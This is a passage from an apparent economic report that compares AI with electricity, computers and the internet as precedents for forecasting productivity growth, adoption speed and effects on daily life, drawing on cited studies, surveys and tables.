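Forecasters often choose a comparable technology first and a reference period second. Those who think AI resembles electricity or the engine look to the early period, and those who think it resembles the computer or the internet look to the late one. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng's statement of the first view, "AI is the new electricity". The economist Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that AI will match even the computer.

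### What makes two technologies alike

People who make these comparisons mostly look at four features.

| Feature | Electricity and engines | Computers and the internet | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New physical goods in the home | Lights, refrigerators, washing machines, cars | Computers, smartphones | Almost none; people use it on devices they already own |
| What it works on | Mostly matter | Mostly information | Mostly information, with robots and cars on a small scale |
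| Effect on labour | Replaced much muscle work | Replaced some clerks and assisted many more | Does whole office tasks, often with a person checking |
| Effect on invention | Made many new products possible | Sped up calculation and search | Helps researchers and solves some problems itself |

The columns overlap more than the table shows. Electricity also carried telephone calls and radio programmes, and computers also control car engines and washing machines.

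The difference between replacing labour and assisting it matters a good deal at home. Taps ended the need to haul water, but a cook who gets a week of dinner ideas from a chatbot still has to shop, chop and wash up.

Which features matter most depends on the forecast. A forecast of what kitchens will look like should give most weight to physical goods and materials, where AI so far resembles the computer, while a forecast of economic growth should give more weight to labour and invention. AI may go beyond both precedents in invention, since neither a dynamo nor a spreadsheet solved a research problem unaided, and some forecasters reject both as reference periods partly for that reason.

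### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) sorts inventions by how long they raise productivity growth. The four economists work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

The light bulb stands for inventions that raise output once. Better lighting helped people work faster and have fewer accidents, but it brought no further direct gains after every workplace had it. If a bulb raises output per hour by 4 percent and takes 20 years to spread, it adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth for 20 years and then nothing, although output stays 4 percent higher.

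The dynamo, which turns motion into electricity, represents general-purpose technologies. Factories had driven their machines with belts from a central engine. Replacing the belts with wires and motors saved energy. Owners could then make further gains by rearranging the factory, because machines no longer had to stand where the belts could reach them. Each new use of such a technology raises growth while it spreads, as the light bulb did, so growth stays higher for decades if new uses keep arriving before the old ones have finished spreading.

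The microscope represents inventions that improve research. These make later discoveries easier, so the four economists expect them to produce a lasting rise in growth. That depends on the tools continuing to improve, because a single doubling of research productivity would offset only about a decade of the decline that Bloom and his co-authors found in chip design.

#### Evidence that AI is a dynamo

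In 2025, Baily and his co-authors thought wide use was the hardest to establish of the three conditions for a general-purpose technology. A Census Bureau survey found about 9 percent of American firms using AI, while a survey by the consultancy McKinsey found 72 percent. Baily and his co-authors attribute the gap to differences in the firms surveyed and the questions asked. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample, mostly small firms, and asks whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. McKinsey's respondents are mainly large corporations, and it counts use in any part of the business, such as marketing.

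*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), which updates their earlier article, puts AI adoption at 17 percent in March 2026 on the Census measure and 88 percent in November 2025 on McKinsey's. It also cites a Gallup poll in which half of American workers had used AI at work but only 13 percent used it daily.

They find better evidence of further inventions, such as ChatGPT, which gave ordinary people a way to use models that had previously required some programming. Others include software that links AI models to robots, and agents (AI systems that carry out several steps towards a goal) that book medical appointments and submit insurance claims. Some product designers now set specifications from which software generates many designs, instead of drawing one object at a time. But firms that were digital from the start adopted earlier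 kinds of AI most readily, because they had the least to reorganise. An old insurer or hospital has more to change, as the owner of a belt-driven factory did when switching to electricity.

The case for continued improvement is the clearest. The four economists count only improvements that deliver more from the same inputs, since a model that performs better because it cost more to train doesn't by itself raise productivity. By that standard, progress has been fast. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. A $349 graphics chip from 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, while a $299 chip from 2024 could do 15.1 trillion, about 50 times as many.

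#### Evidence that AI is a microscope

Baily and colleagues write that generative AI can help researchers sharpen blurred images, fill gaps in data, analyse large amounts of text and draft papers. It can also support "digital twins", computer models of real things such as factories or patients, so that researchers can run some tests on the model instead. In data from the AI company Anthropic, scientists made up 0.9 percent of American workers but accounted for 6.4 percent of requests to its Claude models.

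These figures measure use, and heavy use doesn't prove faster discovery. Tasks directly related to scientific discovery made up less than 1 percent of all requests. Early drafts of the paper cited a 2024 study that seemed to show AI greatly speeding up the discovery of new materials, but the economists removed the citation after the study author's university questioned whether the work was genuine.

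In 2025 they were unsure whether AI could uncover fundamental laws, and quoted an evaluation of one automated research system in which coding errors ruined 5 of 12 experiments. That doubt looks much weaker now. In September 2026, Lambert mentioned in passing that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Mathematics is the easiest case, though, because a proof needs no laboratory, patients or permits.

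#### The computer passes both tests

In 2025, the authors called the case for AI as a general-purpose technology "compelling" and the case for it as a research tool strong. In the summary of their 2026 article, they cite only "suggestive evidence" for each, though they still expect a noteworthy rise in productivity.

Even the stronger wording would not settle which period to use. The computer was a general-purpose technology, as electricity was, and the four economists also list the mainframe and the personal computer among the inventions that improved research. Yet productivity grew slowly for most of the late period. Their evidence is a good reason to expect more from AI than from the light bulb, but it is consistent with AI being like either electricity or the computer.

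Baily and colleagues also suggest that generative AI may be the latest form of the digital revolution. Earlier kinds of AI, such as the software that recommends products and ranks search results, already contribute to recent growth. If their contribution is fading, generative AI must replace it just to keep growth at its current rate. A forecaster who starts from the late period's growth rate and adds extra growth for AI may then count part of the same gain twice.

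### Why AI could fall short of the computer

Frey argues that computers and AI automate different things. Computers sped up calculation and the finding of information, and people could usually trust the results. A spreadsheet might contain a wrong number that somebody typed in, but it did not make up its own arithmetic. AI produces the work itself, such as a legal brief or a piece of code, and it can be wrong in ways that look plausible. Somebody who answers for the result must check it, and needs the very expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this the verification tax:

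net time saved = time saved producing the work − time spent checking it

Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a motion, and AI drafts one in a few minutes. If she can check it in four hours, she saves about six. If she has to retrace every argument and look up every case, checking might take eleven hours, and writing it herself would have been faster.

Frey's evidence comes from both ends of this range. In Brynjolfsson's study of customer service agents, the average productivity gain was about 14 percent, with much larger gains for novices and little for the most experienced. The agents' tasks were standardised, so mistakes were easy to spot. In a randomised trial of experienced programmers working on their own software projects, those with AI tools took about 19 percent longer, mainly because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Frey also describes how opposing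 lawyers discovered fabricated citations in a motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a Manhattan bankruptcy court.

The programming trial used tools from early 2025, and coding systems have improved so much since then that its 19 percent figure is a poor guide to the present. The general argument is harder to dismiss, because although a better model makes fewer mistakes, people may check it less carefully, and an agent that moves money or deletes files can do more damage than a chatbot that writes a bad paragraph.

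Human work needs checking too. A senior lawyer reads a junior's draft, for example, so only the extra checking that AI requires offsets the time it saves. Software can do some of the checking, as when programmers run automatic tests on new code. Frey accepts that AI will speed up work where errors do little harm and results are easy to test. Where errors are serious or results are hard to test, checking limits the speedup. Frey adds that firms which hire fewer juniors because of AI will later have fewer people able to check its work.

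Frey compares AI with "the computer revolution" of the late 1990s and early 2000s, the late period's best stretch for productivity. AI could fall short of those years, disappointing Frey's optimists, and still outperform the late period as a whole.

The argument also applies less to homes than to offices. A family can see at once whether a robot has made the bed properly, but medical or tax advice is harder to check because a confident mistake looks just like a correct answer.

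### Tangible goods and unmet needs

Lambert argues that AI will change daily life only a little by comparing it with the goods that earlier revolutions delivered. These included clothing, plumbing, light, cooking ware, sewing machines, preserved food, photography and bicycles, most of which people still use. In Lambert's comparison, AI has brought a better search engine and amusing pictures. During a few weeks off for a wedding, Lambert used AI only for searches and for creative work such as the seating chart.

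Lambert expects scientific discoveries and new therapies from AI, but thinks the benefits may be too indirect for people to notice. Someone whose life is saved by a new drug will thank the family doctor, and may never hear that an AI company had a part in it. Lambert compares AI to electricity only for knowledge work, which is roughly half of the American economy.

This explains well why AI is unpopular, but less well why life would stay the same. A patient who recovers has a different life whether or not they know what made the recovery possible. Several of the largest changes of the early period were just as indirect. When cities began to filter and chlorinate their water, children survived whose parents had bought no new product and may not have known the engineers existed.

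Lambert also mentions the "Engels' pause", the years from 1790 to 1840, during the first industrial revolution, when British workers' wages stagnated while output per person grew quickly. If that is the right precedent, a lack of tangible benefits for ordinary people in AI's first few years is weak evidence about the next fifty.

The economist Diane Coyle argues in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that growth comes from meeting human needs, so a technology's capabilities matter less than which unsolved problems it solves. She imagines a monk in 1450 who takes about two years to copy an illuminated manuscript. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, Europe was producing millions of books a year. The monk might have concluded that printing would drive economic growth from then on, but printing is now about 0.5 percent of the British economy.

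Coyle cites Nordhaus's finding that an hour of good reading light took about three hours of work to buy in the mid-nineteenth century and under half a second by the late twentieth. Once light was that cheap, people spent their extra income on other things. She expects AI to follow the same course, with value moving to what remains scarce, particularly trust and human relationships.

Coyle's argument is about growth, but a technology with a small share of the economy can have a large effect on daily life. A household that lost its electricity would feel that it had lost much more than 2 percent of its comfort. Still, her question about needs is useful to ask about both periods. The inventions of the early period met basic needs for water, light and safe food. Families today are more likely to complain about the cost of housing, the care of elderly parents, chronic illness and loneliness. Current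 AI does little to lower rents, and it is not clear that people want it to cure loneliness.

### Robots, self-driving cars and medicines

The best argument for comparing AI to electricity is that AI need not stay on screens. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) contrasts steam power with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers, and judges that AI is likely to be a general-purpose technology in its own right. DeLong, an economic historian, points out in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that steam engines ran textile mills but also made railways and ocean liners possible, though DeLong expects AI to take quite a while. Davis (2026), the chief economist of the investment firm Vanguard, expects AI's users to benefit more than its providers. If they are right, AI's equivalents of the refrigerator and the car are still to come, though three candidates already exist.

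#### Household robots

Robots that can do chores are the closest match to the appliances of the early period. The Californian company Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoid robots completed 56 percent of trials in 30 homes they had never been in (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole job. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 percent.

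That is fast progress, but the robots aren't yet reliable enough to be useful at home. If a robot succeeds 56 percent of the time and its failures are independent, it will finish three chores in a row only about one time in six.

Households can already buy a humanoid robot, 1X's NEO, for $20,000. But a person wearing a virtual-reality headset operates it from elsewhere, according to the Russian magazine article *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026), so buying one is closer to hiring a servant over the internet than to buying a refrigerator. According to *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026), NEO's hands can sense touch and control their grip, but the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

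Most humanoid robots do little work. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), the founder of one robotics company estimates that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025, but only a few thousand were working. Customers had bought most of the others for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record in the field, had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026. Sales are rising quickly, with more than 16,000 robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026, but HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* attributes most of that growth to theme parks, shops and public venues.

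#### Self-driving cars

Self-driving taxis are much further along. Waymo was running driverless cars in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it began letting anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa hail one (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

California publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 1.5 million rides there in September 2026, roughly one for every 25 residents and 50 percent more than a year earlier. The cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove between July and September, and Waymo's remote staff had to help about 4 times per 100 rides. According to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million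 in that quarter and lost $2.05 billion.

For most passengers, a driverless taxi is a better version of something they already had, so it resembles an invention of the late period. But for someone who is too old or too blind to drive and lives in a suburb with no buses, it could be as large a change as a first car.

Lambert does not credit self-driving to AI because it developed separately from language models. This is partly a matter of definition, but it affects which historical comparison fits. A forecaster who uses "AI" to mean chatbots and agents will find the computer a natural comparison, while one who includes every machine that learns to see and move will see more resemblance to the electric motor.

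#### Medicines

Medical advances in the early period kept children alive, and AI could in principle do something comparable for other patients. Baily and his co-authors give the example of baricitinib, which researchers identified as a Covid treatment in 2020 using software that maps connections among scientific papers. Hospitals could give it to patients that same year because it was already an arthritis drug. Most new compounds designed with AI are still in trials. Medicine may therefore be where AI most resembles the microscope as a tool for discovery, and also where its discoveries take longest to reach patients.

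### Does the likeness lie in the technology or in the society?

We can test these comparisons by imagining the same technology arriving somewhere else. A mobile phone was an extra telephone for most American families in 2000, but for most Kenyan families it was the first. The phones were much the same, so their effects differed because of differences between the two countries.

Preventing every infant death would have added about six years to American life expectancy in 1915, but would add about five months today. A forecaster who found that AI's medical discoveries had changed life less than those of the earlier period might blame the technology, when there was less left to gain in infancy.

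Lambert and Coyle largely argue this way. AI brings few new goods into American homes partly because those homes already have light, water, refrigeration and transport. Electricity would also have disappointed people if someone had invented it in 1970 in a country that already had all its benefits. But in a village without a doctor, a chatbot that gives sound medical advice would be more like the first water tap than a better search engine.

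Frey's verification tax, the work of checking AI output, comes partly from the technology and partly from institutions. AI makes plausible errors, which better models may reduce. Courts, insurers and professions also require an accountable person to answer for the result. Frey mentions a federal judge in Texas who requires lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-drafted text by traditional research. A country with looser rules would do less checking but have more mistakes.

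Most of the evidence in Baily et al. is about the technology. Falling costs, further inventions and usefulness in research would count in AI's favour in any country, but firms would reorganise faster in some countries than in others. Another fact about the technology is that AI, like the computer, works mainly on information. Capable robots would weaken this similarity more than any other between the two.

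A forecaster can therefore think that AI resembles electricity as a technology and still use the late period for American homes, because today's homes are far more like those of 1970 than those of 1900. Someone forecasting life in rural India could reasonably treat AI as a successor to the computer but expect changes as large as those Americans saw in the early period.

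## How long did earlier technologies take to reach ordinary life, and is AI faster?

A forecaster who compares AI with electricity has to decide which year of electricity's history corresponds to today. Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the forecaster treats these events as equivalent, 2026 corresponds to 1886, when hardly anyone had electric light, and the early period (1900 to 1960) corresponds to 2040 to 2100. Only 3 percent of American homes had electricity in 1900, so the forecaster could believe that AI will change homes as much as electricity did and still expect little change before 2040.

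The choice of 2022 as the starting year is debatable. Researchers have worked on AI since the 1950s, and businesses adopted an earlier generation of machine learning in the 2010s. Counting from 2012 instead would make every later date in the comparison ten years earlier.

### Electricity in factories

The best-known account of why electricity took so long to spread is a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, which compares the dynamo with the computer. Pethokoukis (2023) quotes its main figures in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines.

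In the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, the economist Tim Harford describes the steam-powered factories that electricity had to displace. One steam engine drove all the machines through a long shaft and belts, so it had to burn coal even if only one machine was needed.

Owners electrified these factories in stages. At first, they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved so little that until about 1910 many owners building a new plant still chose steam. Some then tried "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them. Workers could also repair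 one department without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output firms got from the same workers and equipment.

David attributes the delay mainly to the fact that the old factories still worked. An owner would lose money by scrapping a serviceable steam-driven plant, so owners tended to switch to electricity only when old plants wore out or when it was a good time to build new ones. Architects and engineers also had to work out the new layout separately for each industry.

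*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) adds two causes that had little to do with motors. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because state regulation let power companies build large regional networks. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, which gave employers more reason to reorganise work.

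Electricity supplied just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a shared cause.

The surge began 37 years after Edison's power station opened, but it would probably have begun later if immigration had continued or electricity had stayed expensive. So 37 years is a poor estimate of how long such technologies must take.

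### Electricity in homes

About half of American homes had electric light by the mid-1920s, and nearly all had it by 1950. Farms got it last because power companies saw little profit in running lines to scattered houses. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between cities and farm households at more than 30 years.

After a home was connected to electricity, the family still had to buy appliances. Mechanical refrigerators did not reach half of homes until the early 1940s, about 60 years after the first power station opened in 1882. If AI followed the same timeline starting in 2022, its equivalent of the refrigerator would reach half of homes in the early 2080s.

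### The personal computer and the internet

IBM began selling its personal computer in 1981, and most American homes had a computer about 20 years later. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied to this puzzle in a 1990 article. He pointed out that an observer in 1900 was about as far in time from the first light bulbs as David was from the first memory chips and microprocessors, so it was too early to be disappointed by computers' effect on productivity.

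Productivity growth picked up about five years later, so David was right that the gains would come late. But his dates, taken literally, would have put the boom well over ten years too late. If 1990 matches 1900, the boom of the 1920s should have returned in the 2010s. It came between 1995 and 2005, and the 2010s were one of the slowest decades on record.

As with electricity, the gains from computers depended on reorganisation. Around 2000, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that many companies had spent heavily on computers and gained little, while others had gained a great deal. The successful ones had changed how they worked, for example by letting lower-level staff make more decisions or by simplifying their supply chains.

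The delays seem to be getting shorter, but this depends on when the count for computers starts. Kishtainy cites Crafts's finding that steam power raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, some 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. The delay was 37 years for electricity and 14 years for the personal computer, counting from 1981. American companies could buy a computer in 1951, and counting from then gives a delay of 44 years, longer than electricity's.

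The table below shows how much the choice of starting date matters. Each row assumes that AI follows the earlier technology's timetable exactly, beginning in 2022.

| 2022 matches | 2026 matches | Productivity growth picks up | Half of American homes have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1882, Edison's power station | 1886 | 2059 | mid-2060s |
| 1951, first commercial computers | 1955 | 2066 | about 2072 |
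| 1981, IBM's personal computer | 1985 | 2036 | about 2042 |
| 1995, the internet opens fully to business | 1999 | 2022 | about 2028 |

The expected dates of the productivity gains span 44 years, and three of the four rows use digital technologies from the same half-century. Most American adults already use AI, so the last column is wrong in every row if "AI" means chatbots, though it could still be right for household robots.

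### Adoption lags across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The average lag was 45 years.

Researchers seldom had a record of when a country first used a technology, so they inferred the date from how its use grew. Use grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where it is still climbing steeply probably started late. This method estimates that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

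The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has been shrinking for two centuries. In a 2008 version of the paper, a technology invented ten years after another took 4.3 fewer years on average to reach a country. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so digital technology can't have started it.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent ones. These are some of the average lags it found.

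| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag, years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Solar power and electric cars took about as long to spread as technologies from the 1880s, so this table doesn't show that everything now spreads within a few years. The fastest technologies to spread were digital, and 4G was an upgrade to existing networks. Chatbots belong with the internet and 4G, while robots and self-driving cars may have more in common with electric cars.

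The figures may also exaggerate the trend. A technology invented in 2009 can't have a lag of 40 years in data that end in 2023, so any slow recent inventions are missing. The dates of invention are debatable too. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, although Americans were driving electric cars in 1900. Counting from 1900 would make its lag more than a century.

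A technology's arrival in a country is also weak evidence that ordinary people there use it. By the same estimates, developing countries use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as rich countries do. Mobile networks are the exception, as some poorer countries have caught up with or overtaken rich ones.

### Are people and institutions the speed limit?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly even if its abilities keep improving quickly. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but over decades.

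Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to daily life into four stages, each limited in how fast it can move. Researchers develop a new ability, companies build products with it, early users learn to work with the products, and then organisations, laws and professions adapt. The last stage is the hardest to predict because it usually requires many people to agree on a change. They give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

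Better AI doesn't necessarily remove these obstacles. Earlier software has already sped up many of the tasks that AI does well, so the remaining delays often come from legal requirements or approvals. In some fields, competition uses up the gains. For example, if AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many motions, the case may not end any sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it, or may not use it for anything important. Almost a year after the company released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day.

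That example also weakens their case. In August 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that it chose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically, though users hadn't learned anything new. The change removed an obstacle that had looked like slow human learning. Redesigning a product won't remove some other obstacles, such as a hospital's liability for a wrong diagnosis.

In Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology, the economist Robin Hanson argues that AI will take decades to have a large economic effect, as steam, electricity and personal computers did. Firms had to reorganise and invest in other things to benefit from those technologies, and he expects the same of AI. Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, during an earlier boom, and says he gullibly believed the hype. He isn't following the technical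 details this time and thinks he doesn't need to.

This is a nearly pure outside view. It has a good record, but it rests on a handful of technologies, and someone who ignores the details can't notice if AI differs from those technologies in an important way.

Those who expect faster change point to two such differences. One is that AI needs little new equipment in the home or office. The business researcher Andrew McAfee, whom Hanson quotes, expects generative AI to spread quickly because it is delivered over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Appel and colleagues at Anthropic make the same point. Electricity needed power stations, lines and wiring before anyone could switch on a lamp, while most people in rich countries already own a device that can run a chatbot.

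The other difference is that AI might help with its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the view that very capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their use. For example, an AI system might redesign an office, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. The review also lists obstacles that would remain, including regulatory approval, legal liability and organised opposition to AI.

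The first difference is well established, but it mostly speeds up the early stages. The second could speed up reorganisation, but there is much less evidence for it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

### AI compared with earlier technologies at the same age

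The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI since August 2024. Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40 percent had used it by then, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached 20 percent of adults after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20 percent after three.

The adoption rate for generative AI rose from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, or about 2.5 percentage points per quarter, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The 2024 figure is slightly higher than the one first published.

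These comparisons also depend on their starting dates, which are 1981 for the personal computer and 1995 for the internet. If the internet's start were set at 1983, as Fink and colleagues do, it would have taken about 14 years to reach 20 percent.

Adoption figures also depend on price. IBM's first personal computer cost more than $1,500, so anyone who bought one for the home must have expected to use it a lot. Trying a chatbot is free, so a high share of users is weaker evidence that people value it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly criticize a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends join, and with Netflix, which charged a subscription. About a year later, they say, ChatGPT had only 200 million users.

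### Any use and heavy use

Surveys that ask whether people use AI at all give much higher figures than surveys that ask how much they use it.

| Measure (United States) | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | May 2026 | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | May 2026 | 45% |
| Firms that use AI, by the Census Bureau's measure | March 2026 | 17% |
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI daily | 2026 | about 15% |
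| Workers who use AI daily, by Gallup's measure | 2026 | 13% |
| Job tasks for which most of the workers doing them use AI | August 2025 to May 2026 | under 3% |

According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, nearly 90 percent of generative AI users use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. Since 62 percent of adults use generative AI, about 15 percent use it daily, though this estimate combines two surveys. Among the surveys of AI use at work that the lab tracks, one found a recent fall and two found a rise.

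Firms lag behind workers in adopting AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while 41 percent of workers were using generative AI for their jobs that November. The gap exists partly because most firms are small but most workers are not in small firms. Some workers probably also use AI at firms that haven't adopted it. They save some time, but the firm hasn't reorganised its work, much like a factory owner who bought an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts.

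*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026) summarises the most detailed evidence, a survey of nearly 14,000 workers. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which ones they did and which they regularly did with AI. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but no task was done with AI by more than 70 percent of the people who did it.

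Use was highest among computer scientists, at 87 percent, and lowest among animal caretakers, at 5 percent. It was often low in jobs where mistakes or privacy breaches are serious. Based on the work medical secretaries do, researchers would have expected 61 percent of them to use AI, but 17 percent did. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about institutions. But people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more tasks, so heavy use may simply take time to develop.

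AI use is also uneven between countries. Appel and colleagues found that in 2025 Singapore's share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age people. The ratio was about a quarter for India and a fifth for Nigeria. One company's customers are an imperfect sample, but the pattern resembles the early spread of electricity, which reached rich places first. Many people in rural India own a phone that can run a chatbot, so lack of a device can't be the only reason for low use there.

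Light use of AI adds little to the economy. According to Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but it assists only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. If it saves about a quarter of the time in those hours, total labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. People now use AI more often and for longer tasks, so the figure for 2026 is probably higher.

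### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

Brynjolfsson thinks the gains have begun to arrive. He estimates that American productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The government had cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace, so he inferred that productivity was higher because fewer workers than expected had produced the output. He believes firms are leaving the investment phase of his J-curve and entering a "harvest phase", though he says it will take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend.

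The adjusted figures that Frey cites, from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, point the other way. The bank's measure of total factor productivity allows for how hard people and machines are working. It grew only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, while labour productivity grew about 2.5 percent. Some of the gap may come from extra equipment and skills, but such low growth leaves almost no room for a large gain from AI.

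In the CSIS article, Philip Luck, an economist at the Washington think tank, offers another explanation. Firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. Since 2022 they have let hours grow slowly while output has kept growing at its earlier pace, which raises output per hour without any new technology.

Luck tests this by comparing industries. Those that had kept the most surplus workers later had the sharpest slowdown in hours. He also tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None of them predicted which industries cut hours or which had faster productivity growth. But his industry data on productivity end in 2024, when only about a third of workers used generative AI for their jobs. He acknowledges that his results rule out only effects large enough to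 show up in industry-wide figures by then.

Luck's comparison with the 1990s is less convincing. He notes that output growth rose from about 3 to 5 percent a year during the computer boom, whereas recent productivity growth has come from slower growth in hours worked. But if AI replaces workers more directly than the personal computer did, one of its effects could be fewer hours worked.

Generative AI may be too new to have much effect on these figures. The economist Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson and Syverson, thinks that any AI effect in today's statistics comes from the machine learning of the 2010s. If he is right, we can learn little about chatbots from the 2025 speedup.

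### The bet between Gordon and Brynjolfsson

Gordon and Brynjolfsson have a public bet on productivity growth in the 2020s. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in American private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029 (terms quoted in McAfee 2026, *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*). Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s, so the growth rate would have to rise by more than 60 percent for Brynjolfsson to win.

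Brynjolfsson is ahead in his bet with Gordon, although in February 2026 he was not yet claiming victory. Productivity has grown about 2.1 percent a year since 2019. If that was the average for the first six and a half years of the bet, Brynjolfsson would win with growth of about 1.2 percent a year for the rest of the decade. That is barely faster than in the 2010s, so Gordon needs growth to fall back to about that decade's slow pace or lower.

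A win for Brynjolfsson would not prove that AI caused the growth. The bet covers the pandemic years, before ChatGPT existed, and it counts productivity gains from shedding surplus workers as much as gains from new technology. If Luck is right, firms may resume normal hiring and productivity growth may fall back before 2029, which is Gordon's best chance of winning.

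## How much does a forecast change when the reference period changes?

Some economists use a historical period to calculate their AI forecasts, so a reader can substitute another period and see how much the forecast changes. Forecasts of the extra output from AI after ten years often change by a factor of two or three. Using electricity instead of the computer raises the forecast in one calculation, which relies on electricity's effect on productivity, and lowers it in another, which relies on how fast electricity spread.

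### Borrowing a productivity surge

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, assume that AI will raise productivity growth by as much as an earlier technology did. They use two past waves of growth in output per hour as reference periods.

| Wave | Growth before | Growth during | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8% a year (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) |
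| Digital technology in the United States | 1.4% a year (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) |

Growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in the first wave and 0.8 in the second. To turn a rise in growth into extra output, a forecaster compounds it:

extra output after n years ≈ (1 + rise in growth)ⁿ − 1

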